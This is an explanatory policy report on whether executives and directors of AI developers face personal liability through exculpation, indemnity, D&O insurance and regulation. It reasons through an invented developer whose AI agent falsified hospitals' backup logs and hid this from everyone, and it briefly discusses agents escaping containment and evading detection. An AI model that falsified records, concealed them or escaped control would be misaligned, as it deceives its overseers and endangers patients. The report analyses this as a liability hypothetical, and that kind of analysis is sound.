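Until August 2022, a charter could protect only directors. *Amendments to the DGCL Permit Officer Exculpation* (Zeberkiewicz and Greco, 2022) says that for years there had seemed to be no compelling reason to protect officers, but that recent court decisions had changed this. In class actions over mergers, shareholders had been suing officers for the kind of carelessness that the charter excused in directors. The amendment lets a charter protect certain senior officers, including the chief executive and the heads of finance and legal affairs, when shareholders sue for themselves, as they do in these class actions (JD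 Supra, *Delaware Extends Exculpation Rights to Senior Officers*). A charter still cannot protect officers when the company sues them or a shareholder sues on its behalf, so companies can recover from careless managers.

Legally, then, the chief executive of Larkfield, the invented AI developer, is more exposed than its directors. If she was grossly negligent in preparing the release and they were grossly negligent in approving it, only she could owe the company damages. But a shareholder would rarely be able to pursue that claim, because the decision to sue her would usually stay with the board. She would be at greater risk if a new board chose to sue, or if Larkfield went bankrupt and a trustee took over its claims. If she also sat on the board, the clause would cover her vote as a director but not her work as chief executive.

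### What the company may pay

Indemnification is the company's payment of a director's or officer's legal costs, settlements or judgments. Section 145 of the Delaware Code allows much broader indemnification in suits by outsiders than in derivative suits.

If a bereaved family, a regulator or a prosecutor brings the case, the company can pay the executive's legal costs and any settlement, judgment or fine. It can do so only if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed that her conduct was in the company's interests, or at least not opposed to them. In a criminal case, she must also have had no reasonable cause to believe that she was breaking the law.

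In a derivative suit, Larkfield can pay a director's legal costs but not the judgment, because she would be paying Larkfield with its own money. If the court finds her liable to Larkfield, it cannot pay even her legal costs unless the court considers it fair.

Companies can pay an executive's legal bills as they arrive, in return for her promise to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify for indemnification. Nearly all companies commit in advance to indemnify their directors as far as the law allows, according to Black and colleagues. If a director or officer wins, "on the merits or otherwise", the company must pay her costs, even if she won only because the plaintiff missed a deadline.

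Directors who are not parties to the case, or independent lawyers, normally decide whether a current director or officer acted in good faith. A conviction does not by itself prevent them from finding that she did. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a violation she did not know about, but her ignorance also helps to show good faith, so the company can probably pay her fine. Under this rule, a company could probably have paid the $250 that John Park was fined over rodents in Acme's warehouse.

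### Insurance and the Murdock case

Directors' and officers' insurance usually has three parts. Side A pays individuals directly when the company can't or won't indemnify them, Side B reimburses the company when it does, and Side C covers claims against the company itself. Side A matters most in a derivative suit, because section 145 lets a company buy insurance against liabilities that it may not indemnify.

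Insurers do not cover deliberate fraud or illegal profits, and many policies also exclude wilful law-breaking. Black and colleagues point out that these exclusions are narrower than Delaware's definition of bad faith. A director who consciously neglected safety could lose the protection of the charter and the company but still be insured. The exclusions also normally apply only after a final judgment against the director, so an insurer cannot rely on an allegation, however strong the evidence.

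RSUI Indemnity Co. v. Murdock (2021) shows how much this matters. David Murdock, chief executive of the fruit company Dole, bought out its other shareholders in 2013. According to Carlton Fields' *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Insurability of Fraud and Larger Settlement Allocation Rule*, a judge later found that he and Dole's president had breached their duty of loyalty through intentional and fraudulent acts. The parties settled before the court entered a final judgment, and RSUI, one of Dole's insurers, refused to contribute.

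The Delaware Supreme Court ruled unanimously that RSUI had to pay. Noreuil and Gill (2021) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Holds That Fraud Is Insurable Under D&O Policy* that the court held that Delaware's public policy does not forbid insurance against fraud. The court also held that the exclusion for fraud did not apply. Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Supreme Court Finds D&O Coverage Applies To Fraudulent Conduct* reports that RSUI had to pay more than $12 million. The court added that the law of the state of incorporation will most often govern a D&O policy, so directors of Delaware companies can usually rely on the ruling wherever they work.

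Everyone in a lawsuit therefore has a reason to settle. The directors avoid a final finding that could end their insurance. If the plaintiff proves deliberate law-breaking, the insurer can stop paying and she must collect from individuals. Insurers usually agree to settle as well. Black and colleagues explain that the insurer pays for defence lawyers whom the directors choose, and that an insurer that unreasonably rejects a settlement can owe all of a later judgment, even the part above the policy's limit.

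### A $300 million claim against Larkfield's directors

Suppose that Larkfield is solvent, has an exculpation clause and has bought $250 million of directors' and officers' insurance. That is slightly more than the $240 million that insurers paid in a derivative suit over fake customer accounts at Wells Fargo, which the plaintiffs' lawyers called the largest insurer-funded payment of its kind, according to The D&O Diary. Suppose also that Larkfield pays the legal bills separately, so that they don't use up the insurance.

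| Claim and result | Charter clause | Larkfield may pay | Insurer pays | Left for the directors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit alleging only carelessness | Ends the claim | Legal costs | Nothing | Nothing |
| $300 million derivative settlement, bad faith alleged | No help | Legal costs | $250 million | $50 million |
| $300 million derivative judgment for consciously neglecting safety | No help | Legal costs, if the court agrees | $250 million | $50 million, and perhaps legal costs |
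| $300 million derivative judgment for deliberate law-breaking | No help | Legal costs, if the court agrees | Probably nothing | $300 million, and perhaps legal costs |
| $300 million settlement or judgment in patients' negligence suits | Does not apply | All of it, if the directors acted in good faith | Not needed | Nothing |

The directors would probably never pay the $50 million in the second row. They would refuse, and the shareholder's lawyers would settle for about the $250 million on offer rather than risk a trial. The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021) reports that insurance was to fund all of Boeing's settlement, and Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement* reports that insurers also covered Meta's $190 million.

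A judgment is harder to reduce. Ten directors could split $50 million into $5 million each, but a court can normally let the plaintiff collect the full amount from any one of them, so the richest director faces the greatest risk. The fourth row is the most worrying for AI developers because a claim over a knowing violation of a safety statute is the oversight claim most likely to survive a motion to dismiss, and also the one most likely to leave directors without insurance if they litigate to a final judgment and lose.

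In the patients' suits, a director who acted in bad faith could not get indemnity from Larkfield. Her directors' and officers' policy might not help either, because these policies usually exclude claims for bodily injury, which companies insure separately. But Larkfield would normally be liable to the patients too, and they would rather collect from it than from her.

### How often directors have paid

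Black and colleagues looked for every case between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies (those who did not also manage the business) had paid damages or legal costs with their own money. Because court records rarely show who paid, they also interviewed senior lawyers at 91 firms, as well as insurers and brokers. They found 13 cases, while shareholders filed 3,239 federal securities suits against public companies between 1991 and 2004 alone.

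Ten of the 13 cases involved failures of oversight, and in nine of those ten the company was insolvent. The exception was Van Gorkom, which was also the only case in which directors paid after a trial. The case settled for $23.5 million, but the company, Trans Union, had only $10 million of insurance. According to the public account, Trans Union's buyer covered the rest and asked each director to give $135,000 to charity. In the best-known of the other cases, twelve directors of WorldCom, a telecommunications company that collapsed in an accounting fraud, paid $24.75 million, and ten directors of Enron paid $13 million to settle with investors.

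A later study, *How Protective Is D&O Insurance in Securities Class Actions?* (Klausner, Hegland and Goforth, 2013), found that outside directors had paid in 13 of 660 settlements of securities class actions filed from 2000 to 2005. It found no such payments in cases filed from 2006 to 2010, although 18% of those cases were still open. Officers paid more often, in 5.45% of settlements in the earlier group and 2% in the later one. In the later group, half of the officers' payments were $600,000 or less, but one was $30 million.

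Thirteen payments in cases filed over six years is a higher rate than the first study found over 25 years. Some of these cases ended after that study did. Former directors of Peregrine Systems, a bankrupt software company, settled for $55.95 million in 2009, and Mondaq (2009) reported that much of it was likely to come from their own assets. Five outside directors of Just for Feet, a bankrupt shoe retailer, paid $41.5 million to settle a trustee's claim when only $100,000 of insurance remained. Still, 2% of settlements is a small share, and it would be smaller if it counted the suits that judges dismissed.

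None of these figures measures the risk in a derivative suit over AI. In a securities class action, a solvent company can pay whatever the insurer doesn't, but in a derivative suit it can't. Derivative settlements have also grown. Gallagher's *The Rise of Shareholder Derivative Actions* uses a sample of 40 settlements of roughly $30 million or more between 2005 and 2023, of which 22 came in the last four years and totalled almost $4 billion. Gallagher is an insurance broker and benefits when directors worry about these suits, but the largest settlement in its sample, for $735 million, did cost individuals money. Tesla's directors agreed to return pay that a shareholder called excessive. They were accused of enriching themselves, and directors are much more likely to lose their own money over that than over failing to supervise safety.

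Black and colleagues describe a "perfect storm" in which outside directors would be likely to pay. The company is insolvent and underinsured, investors have a strong securities claim (typically over a misleading prospectus), and the directors or officers most to blame are rich. Two AI developers, Anthropic and SpaceX, already fit part of this description. Both sold shares to the public in 2026, and their founders are very wealthy. Both companies are far from insolvent, but a catastrophe could cost more than any developer can pay. If an accident bankrupted a newly listed developer and revealed that its prospectus had hidden a known fault, investors would have strong reason to sue the founders personally. The developer could not indemnify the founders, and might have struggled to even before its bankruptcy, because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) opposes indemnification for this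 kind of claim.

### Insurers' exclusions for AI

Some insurers are trying to avoid paying for harm that AI causes. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injuries to outsiders, and through policies for professional mistakes. If Larkfield's policies had these exclusions, it would have to compensate patients from its own funds, and its directors would be worse off only if it ran out of money.

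An exclusion in Side A would affect directors immediately, because Larkfield could not pay a derivative settlement in the insurer's place. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted such an exclusion for directors' and officers' policies. Its wording could exclude almost any claim about developing or using AI, which would make a policy nearly useless to an AI developer's board.

Developers have been able to bargain because insurers have been competing hard for customers. The rating firm AM Best found that premiums for directors' and officers' insurance fell in 2025 for the fourth year running and that insurers still had plenty of capacity (Hemenway, 2026, *D&O Market Expected to Tighten Under Pressure, Says AM Best*). In such a market, a company that dislikes one insurer's exclusion can often go to another. But AM Best also saw warning signs, as insurers' claims costs rose by five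 percentage points in 2025, to 54.5% of premiums, and claims were staying open longer. If insurers lose money and start to withdraw, those that remain will find it easier to insist on AI exclusions.

Insurers are divided on how to handle AI, and policies that don't mention it could lead to disputes over claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026) in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Pricing is also difficult because the costs of AI lawsuits could take years to emerge, as Snape (2026) noted in December in *Could AI lawsuits expose D&O's pricing problem?*. An insurer that sells a developer a cheap policy now may demand an AI exclusion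 at renewal. These policies normally cover claims that arrive while the policy is in force, whenever the conduct occurred, so the new exclusion could apply to a release that the board approved under the old policy.

The largest developers have an alternative to commercial insurance. Since 2022, Delaware has expressly allowed a company to insure its directors through a captive, which is an insurer the company owns (Morgan Lewis, *Delaware Fully Embraces Captive Insurance as an Option to Protect Directors*, 2022). A captive can pay a derivative settlement that the company could not pay directly, but it must not cover deliberate fraud or knowing law-breaking that a final judgment has established. A company worth $1.5 trillion could easily put $300 million into a captive. If commercial insurers stop covering AI companies, directors of small developers will probably lose their protection well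 before directors of Anthropic or Google do.

### What an executive cannot pass on

No one else can serve an executive's prison sentence, and no company or insurer can undo a ban, such as the 12-year exclusion from federal health programmes that the Purdue executives challenged.

Regulators impose bans and personal penalties much more readily than private plaintiffs collect damages from individuals. Klausner and colleagues examined 65 pairs of cases in which the SEC and private investors pursued the same people for the same conduct. The SEC obtained a financial penalty or a ban on running public companies in 60 of them. An officer also paid towards the investors' settlement in only five of those 60.

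Executives must pay some fines themselves, despite the general rule in section 145. The federal law against bribing foreign officials forbids a company to pay fines imposed on its directors, officers and employees, and the SEC normally requires people who settle to promise not to seek reimbursement for their penalties.

Black and colleagues conclude that directors who perform badly have more to fear from lost time, aggravation and harm to their reputations than from paying damages. A settlement can also limit those losses. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) noted that the Meta settlement spared Mark Zuckerberg from testifying.

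## Does the threat of personal liability change what executives do?

If companies and insurers pay almost every settlement, the threat of damages may not make executives much more careful. Economists have worked out when a personal penalty should change behaviour, and researchers have measured what happened to companies when states weakened the threat of personal liability. That research is mostly about accounts, loans and share prices, so applying it to the release of an AI model requires some inference.

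### Why punish the individual if the company pays?

A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes already has a reason to make its staff careful. It can withhold their pay, dismiss them or sue them. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the state has reason to punish employees as well, because a company can't take more from an employee than he has, and he can often do far more harm than that.

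In their example, a worker's carelessness can cause a $500,000 accident. Taking care costs him $2,000 in effort and cuts the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. The expected harm falls from $20,000 to $5,000, so society gains from his effort. But because the risk falls by only three percentage points, he gains only if an accident would cost him more than about $66,700. The worst his employer can do is withhold his pay of about $32,000, so he doesn't take care.

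If the state can also fine the worker $100,000, an accident would cost him about $133,000 in lost pay and fines, so he takes care. His employer has to pay him a little more to accept the risk of a fine but saves much more on accidents, so its total cost per worker falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Employers can therefore gain from a law that exposes their staff to fines.

Where fines are not enough, Polinsky and Shavell would add prison if its cost to society is low enough. They would punish employees only for carelessness but make the company pay whether or not anyone was careless. An employee who takes the required care then avoids all punishment, which gives him a strong reason to take it. If courts made no mistakes, the state would never have to imprison anyone.

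The argument assumes that someone at the company wants to discipline the employee. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls the shareholder vote, so nobody inside the company can easily dismiss him, which strengthens the case for an outside penalty. The argument also assumes that the company can pay for all the harm it causes. If a misaligned model did more damage than its developer was worth, the developer would bear only part of the cost and would have too little reason to demand care from anyone.

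Polinsky and Shavell doubted in 1993 that even top executives were usually worth several million dollars. Some founders of AI companies are now worth billions, so they have much more to lose, but only if a court can make them pay. Polinsky and Shavell would let employees buy insurance on condition that the employee and the company together bear the full cost of the harm. A catastrophe that cost more than they could pay would not meet that condition.

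### How liability can discourage a company from looking

*The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) introduced a different argument, that liability can make a company less willing to investigate itself. Monitoring staff deters some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers more of the wrongdoing that still happens, and the government may obtain the evidence. If the company has to pay for every offence that comes to light, monitoring can increase what it owes.

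*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) shows how fines can discourage a company from monitoring its employees. In its example, five employees break the law if nobody monitors them. The authorities detect one offence in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the offences. The company then expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It is therefore better off not monitoring, even though monitoring would prevent two offences. A larger fine doesn't help, because it also raises the amount the company expects to pay if it monitors.

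Arlen and Kraakman would reduce the penalty for companies that monitor, investigate and report properly, while still making them pay for the harm. For this to work, courts have to know what proper monitoring is. That would be difficult for AI, because even developers disagree about which tests are adequate.

The model covers companies, and mainly deliberate wrongdoing that the authorities might never discover. The accident at Larkfield, the invented company whose AI agent falsified hospitals' backup logs, would be hard to hide. Forty hospitals would notice their records were gone whether or not Larkfield had tested the agent. But the test results would show who had known about the false logs, and an executive's liability often depends on what the executive knew.

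*Evolution of Director Oversight Duties and Liability under Caremark* (Arlen, 2023) applies similar reasoning to directors. A director who learns that the company is breaking the law has to stop it, so the company can sometimes make more money if she doesn't find out. Arlen thinks the original Caremark decision made it too easy to avoid finding out, because it let directors review policies and staff training without asking about the violations the company had detected.

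Arlen would require boards to obtain information about serious suspected violations and to directly oversee the investigations. But she would keep bad faith as the test for liability. If directors had to pay for every violation that came to light, they would spend too much on prevention and resist detecting or reporting violations. A negligence test would achieve nothing if judges applied the business judgment rule. Without that rule, judges would have to decide whether a company's precautions were the right ones, and Arlen thinks they lack the information to do that.

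### What a dangerous release might cost an executive

An example with invented figures shows how small the threat of damages can be. Suppose Larkfield's chief executive will receive a $20 million bonus if the agent is released on time. The chance of a disaster is 1 in 100. If one happens, the chance that someone wins a $100 million claim against her is 1 in 5. Larkfield and its insurers would pay 95% of that, leaving her to pay $5 million. Her expected personal cost is 1/100 × 1/5 × $5 million, or $10,000.

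| Change to the example | Expected personal cost |
|---|---|
| No change | $10,000 |
| A claim succeeds after every disaster | $50,000 |
| The chance of a disaster is 1 in 10 | $100,000 |
| She has no insurance or indemnity | $200,000 |
| All three changes together | $10 million |

Even with all three changes, she would expect to lose only half her bonus. If a disaster were certain and nothing else changed, she would expect to pay $1 million. The threat gives her little reason to pay for extra safety, since a test that halved the original risk would reduce her expected payment by only $5,000.

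If she faced a prison sentence and a lifetime ban from the industry instead of damages, and would give up $200 million to avoid them, the expected cost at the same odds of 1 in 500 would be $400,000. That is forty times the original figure, but still only 2% of her bonus. To outweigh the bonus at those odds, the punishment would have to seem as bad to her as losing $10 billion.

Making punishment more likely would do more to deter executives. If an executive who skipped a required test had a 1 in 4 chance of a punishment as bad for her as losing $200 million, whether or not a disaster followed, her expected cost would be $50 million. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely small fine deters people more than an unlikely large one with the same expected cost.

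This calculation covers only what the law adds. The chief executive might also fear losing her job, her reputation and the value of her shares, and she presumably doesn't want patients to die. People also don't always weigh small risks this coolly, and an executive who can vividly imagine prison may take a 1 in 500 chance of it very seriously. Buell (2017) observes in *Criminally Bad Management* that civil liability and pay arrangements have limited effects on managers, which is one reason people turn to criminal law.

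Lawsuits can also influence directors who never pay anything. Shapira (2023) argues that Delaware's company law influences directors less through penalties than through their reputations and ideas about how they should behave. After the 2021 Boeing ruling, lawyers changed their advice to directors, and the press covered the case more heavily and in a different tone. If Shapira is right, the $10,000 figure leaves out much of the effect on a listed company's board. It is less clear that reputation would restrain a founder who expects to be admired for launching first.

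### What happened when Nevada reduced liability

The best evidence on whether the threat of personal liability changes executives' behavior comes from Nevada. In June 2001, the state changed its rules so that, by default, directors and officers owe damages for breaching their duties only if they committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of law. *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) explains that the change applied to every company incorporated in Nevada without a shareholder vote. Researchers could therefore compare how these companies and companies incorporated elsewhere changed after 2001.

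*Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (Donelson and Yust, 2014) found that Nevada companies lost value and performed worse after the change. The loss was greatest at companies whose investors already had little protection from managers. Chief executives' pay became less closely tied to performance, and companies had to correct errors in their published accounts more often. The increase in corrections is the most relevant result for AI, because boards and senior managers supervise the checking of accounts before publication, as they supervise safety testing.

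*Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar, 2017) disputes the loss of value that Donelson and Yust found in their study of 132 companies. Eldar argues that the companies they chose for comparison distorted the result. About two-thirds of the Nevada companies in his own sample had already given their managers similar protection, so the new law changed little for them. He followed the share prices of 106 companies around the time the law passed and found no negative effect. When he repeated Donelson and Yust's analysis with companies that had moved into or out of Nevada, making 204 in all, the fall in value was trivial and not statistically significant.

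Lenders seem to have thought the law mattered. Chen, Li and Shen found in *Litigation Risk and Debt Contracting* (2020) that lenders charged Nevada companies higher interest and imposed more restrictive terms after the change. That is hard to explain if the law made no practical difference, although lenders could have been wrong about the risk.

Nevada weakened shareholders' rights again with Senate Bill 203 in 2017. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2026), in *What are the costs of weakening shareholder primacy?*, estimate that affected companies lost more than 4% of their value compared with companies elsewhere. According to the Cato Institute's publication of the same title, shareholders brought fewer lawsuits, and large companies lost nearly twice as much value as small ones. The difference by size matters because the median Nevada company in Eldar's data had assets of only about $17 million,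 and results from such companies would be a poor guide to a developer worth hundreds of billions.

Newswise's *New Study Highlights Risks of Investing in Nevada-Based Companies* reports that Michal Barzuza and David Smith found that Nevada companies correct their accounts 40% more often than the national average. This does not by itself show that weak liability made managers careless, because careless managers may have preferred Nevada in the first place. Eldar found that the small companies that chose Nevada were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but that the average American company would gain nothing by moving there and might lose.

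### What happened when states restricted derivative suits

Between 1989 and 2005, many states began requiring shareholders to ask the board before bringing any derivative suit, even when asking was futile. If the threat of these suits makes managers behave better, companies should have become worse after the change.

The results conflict. Nam Nguyen, Hieu Phan and Eunju Lee found that companies borrowed more afterwards and became more valuable, according to National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?* *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Innovation* (Lin, Liu and Manso, 2021) found that companies spent more on research and obtained more patents in fields new to them. That supports executives' claim that fear of lawsuits discourages worthwhile risks, but patent counts don't show whether the new products were safe.

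Studies disagree about whether the threat of litigation makes companies disclose more or less. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies published more earnings forecasts once derivative suits became harder to bring. Joel Houston and three co-authors, whose work JD Supra summarises, studied other legal changes, including Nevada's in 2001. They found that companies published fewer forecasts when they expected the risk of litigation to fall. Both results could be right, because forecasting bad results can protect a company from accusations that it hid them, but a forecast that turns out wrong can give investors a reason to sue.

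*Director–Liability–Reduction Laws and Conditional Conservatism* examined state laws that reduced the liability of directors who were not also managers. After these laws, companies became slower to report poor performance relative to good performance, which is consistent with directors monitoring less closely. The effect was smaller where powerful shareholders or lenders demanded prompt reporting of bad news. An AI developer's directors also need to hear bad news early, including about safety, so this is some evidence that liability could help.

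Increasing liability does not necessarily make a company more valuable either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes a Delaware Supreme Court ruling that increased directors' risk of being sued. Company values fell, although some companies responded by changing their pay committees, apparently to improve oversight. The post suggests that there may be an ideal level of liability and that shareholders lose when the law moves above or below it.

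### How far the evidence applies to safety

None of these studies counted injuries or unsafe products. Most measured effects on shareholders, who can lose from a rule that benefits everyone else. Arlen points out that corporate crime is often profitable and that preventing it is expensive. If liability worked as intended and stopped a company from selling a profitable but dangerous product, the company's share price might fall as a result.

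*Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) separates two purposes that Delaware's duty of oversight combines: protecting investors from managers, and making companies obey laws that protect the public. The Nevada results mostly concern investors. They suggest that managers respond to personal liability, but a 4% loss of value is almost no evidence about whether a threat of the same size would prevent an accident.

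A more useful study would compare boards' safety oversight or companies' accident rates before and after Marchand, the 2019 ruling about contaminated ice cream, but none appears to have been published. Shiman found in *Oversizing Caremark* that the apparently stricter duty has changed boardroom practice even though courts rarely impose liability. That fits Shapira's account of lawyers' advice and reputation, but changes in boardroom practice don't necessarily make products safer.

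The falling success rate of oversight claims is only weak evidence that the threat of liability changes what boards do. In the 14 months after Marchand, about 44% of the claims that courts ruled on survived a motion to dismiss, according to *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023). Of the next 12 rulings, only the one about Boeing allowed a claim to proceed. The article suggests that boards may have improved their risk policies in the meantime, but shareholders may also have brought weaker cases. With so few rulings, chance could explain much of the fall.

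### When the executive knows about the danger

Liability is most likely to work when an executive knows about a specific danger and can still do something about it. Suppose 1 in 25 agents like Larkfield's has the false-log flaw, and a flawed agent causes a disaster a quarter of the time. The overall chance of a disaster is still 1 in 100. But if the chief executive knows her agent has the flaw, she faces a 1 in 4 chance.

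Her knowledge also helps a plaintiff. Suppose a written warning raises the chance of a successful claim to 1 in 2. Suppose too that a court finds she knowingly broke a safety law, so neither Larkfield nor an insurer will pay. Her expected cost is now 1/4 × 1/2 × $100 million, or $12.5 million. If fixing the flaw would delay the release and cost her $1 million of her bonus, she is better off fixing it. If it would cost her the whole $20 million, the threat of liability would still not be enough to make fixing it worthwhile for her.

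The threat of personal liability changes executives' behavior most when the warning is specific, the fix is cheap and the law is clear. Without a safety statute, an executive's expected cost would be much lower, because she would be more likely to win in court and to keep her insurance.

### When nobody has found the danger

An executive can't decide to fix a flaw that nobody has found, so liability can reduce the danger from undiscovered flaws only if it gives her a reason to look for them. A rule that holds her liable because she knew about a flaw can give her a reason not to look.

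Suppose a free test would reliably find the false-log flaw, and the $1 million fix would remove it. The chief executive can skip the test, run it and fix any flaw, or run it and release the agent anyway. Her expected cost depends on how a court treats an executive who chose not to test.

| Her choice | If a court excuses her ignorance | If a court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge |
|---|---|---|
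| Skips the test | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| Tests and fixes any flaw | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Tests and releases anyway | $500,000 | $500,000 |

If a court excuses ignorance, the executive's best choice is to skip the test, even though the test is free and the fix would prevent the disaster. A harsher penalty for knowing violations would not change that, because she can avoid it by not testing. If a court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, her best choice is to run the test and fix any flaw.

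American law already gives executives and directors some reason to find out whether an AI system is dangerous, through the criminal rule on deliberate ignorance, claims against directors who set up no way of monitoring risks, and negligence suits by victims. But the company normally pays negligence claims, which give executives the clearest reason to test. Executives are most likely to pay out of their own pockets for knowing violations, and liability that depends on knowledge rewards them for not finding out. The second Boeing ruling made this worse, because a vague report to the board now creates less risk for directors than a precise one.

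Deliberate ignorance is harder to arrange in a real company than in a table. Engineers test products because customers won't buy ones that fail, and they record the results. An executive who told them to stop testing would create evidence against herself. More likely, nobody orders a test that might reveal a problem, or the team that finds a worrying result doesn't pass it on.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts, which let serious safety problems persist while companies followed formal procedures. Kierans and colleagues worry that AI developers could repeat this, especially when they use powerful models internally and outsiders can't see what the models are doing.

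Even thorough testing would miss some flaws. If Larkfield ran every test experts recommended and the agent still concealed the false logs, a negligence rule would not punish the chief executive. A harsher rule could not have helped her find the flaw; it could only have encouraged her to release the agent to fewer hospitals or wait for better tests.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that holding people liable will not be enough once AI agents make large numbers of decisions that no human reviews. They propose human-owned companies run by AI agents. A court could take money from such a company if its agents caused harm, which would give the agents a reason to obey the law. Their argument fits Larkfield, where the agent falsified logs without telling anyone. Their proposal depends on agents needing the company's assets to reach their goals and expecting to lose them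 if they misbehave, so it would do little to deter an agent that expected to escape detection.

### Too much caution and too few directors

The threat of liability could also make executives too careful. Polinsky and Shavell explain that if courts sometimes punish people who met the required standard, employees will take more care than is worthwhile or avoid useful activities. Patients injured by a medical AI system can sue, but those who would have been saved by an earlier release are unlikely to sue over the delay. Shapira thinks the 2021 Boeing ruling may have weakened company law's protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to see a disaster as more predictable than it was.

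Outside directors seem more likely than the chief executive to be too cautious. Larkfield's chief executive stands to gain $20 million from an on-time release. An outside director might receive $400,000 a year whether or not the release is on time, and could still face years of litigation, so she has good reason to vote for another month of testing. Such caution could help in a company where everyone else wants to launch, but it could also lead a board to ask for studies that protect its members without making the product safer.

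Capable people may refuse to join boards if the risk of personal liability is too high. Companies that move to Nevada sometimes give this reason. Eldar quotes Warrantech, which told shareholders that the move would help it attract and keep qualified directors. The argument deserves some scepticism because the managers who make it also benefit from the protection, especially since outside directors rarely pay with their own money.

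People may respond to the liability risk they perceive, and the effect on who serves on boards may matter more than the effect on how many people do. A cautious engineer who takes safety law seriously might decline a seat on an AI developer's board, while someone less worried about lawsuits or accidents accepts it. Stricter liability could then leave the board with less of the expertise it was meant to encourage.

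### Races between companies

Kierans and colleagues warn that competition encourages AI developers to put new capabilities ahead of safety. Competition gives an executive more reason to release on time, and it reduces how much a delay helps the public. If Larkfield waits three months and a rival sells hospitals an equally dangerous agent in the meantime, Larkfield loses customers and protects few patients.

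The effect of liability therefore depends largely on whether the rival's executives face the same threat. If they do, each company can delay with less fear that the other will rush ahead, so a penalty too small to change an executive's mind if she faced it alone might still slow both companies. If the rival is in a country where American courts can't reach its executives, liability might only move the dangerous release abroad. The argument is weaker when the danger is mainly to the developer's own customers, because customers such as hospitals might prefer the company that waited.

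### Disasters that leave no court to fear

An executive's expected legal cost depends on whether someone can sue her afterwards. In ordinary accidents, more harm usually means more plaintiffs and larger claims. But Kierans and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI system could cause more harm than any industry could pay for, and in the most extreme case there would be no functioning courts or surviving plaintiffs. Her expected legal cost would then be zero. A threat of prison would also add nothing to the strong personal reasons she already has to avoid such a disaster.

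Liability could still reduce the risk of an extreme disaster if the same carelessness also caused smaller accidents. A developer that fails to contain its agents may have several minor escapes before a serious one. If executives were personally liable for the minor escapes, they would have a reason to improve containment while courts could still enforce the law. This would not help with a model that behaved well until it was capable of causing a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier accident to punish.

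## What stronger rules have been tried or proposed?

If the law assigns a duty to a particular person, a regulator can punish that person for carelessness before anyone gets hurt. Britain has regulated senior bankers this way since 2016, and American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts since 2002. Most proposals for AI would instead punish the company, usually after the harm has occurred.

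### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, quotes this line in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). The PRA runs the regime with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets.

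The regime has three main parts:

1. A regulator must approve a senior manager before she starts work. The rule covers chief executives, heads of finance and operations, and some outside directors, such as the chair of the risk committee.
2. The firm must write down what she is responsible for and draw up a map of all its senior managers' duties. It must give certain duties, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, to someone on that map.
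3. She must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under control and within the rules, including when she delegates.

If a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area of responsibility, a regulator can penalise her for failing to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her job. The regulator has to prove the failure. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began. The penalties include unlimited fines, public censure and bans. FCA rules forbid a firm to pay a manager's fine or insure her against it, although insurance can cover her legal costs.

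Carelessness is enough for a penalty, whereas a shareholder suing over failed oversight in Delaware has to prove bad faith. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail commits a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of her.

The case closest to an AI release involved TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. He had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its supplier was ready to run the system. Nobody accused him of wanting the failure or knowing it would happen.

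Under similar rules, a regulator could have acted against an executive at Larkfield, the invented company whose AI agent falsified hospitals' backup logs, before any hospital lost its records. It could have asked who was responsible for safety testing and what that person had done about the false logs. But Larkfield would also have to be subject to binding standards, and AI developers have far fewer of these than British banks do. The banks must follow both broad and detailed rules on managing risk, so a regulator can usually identify a breach.

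### Few penalties in ten years

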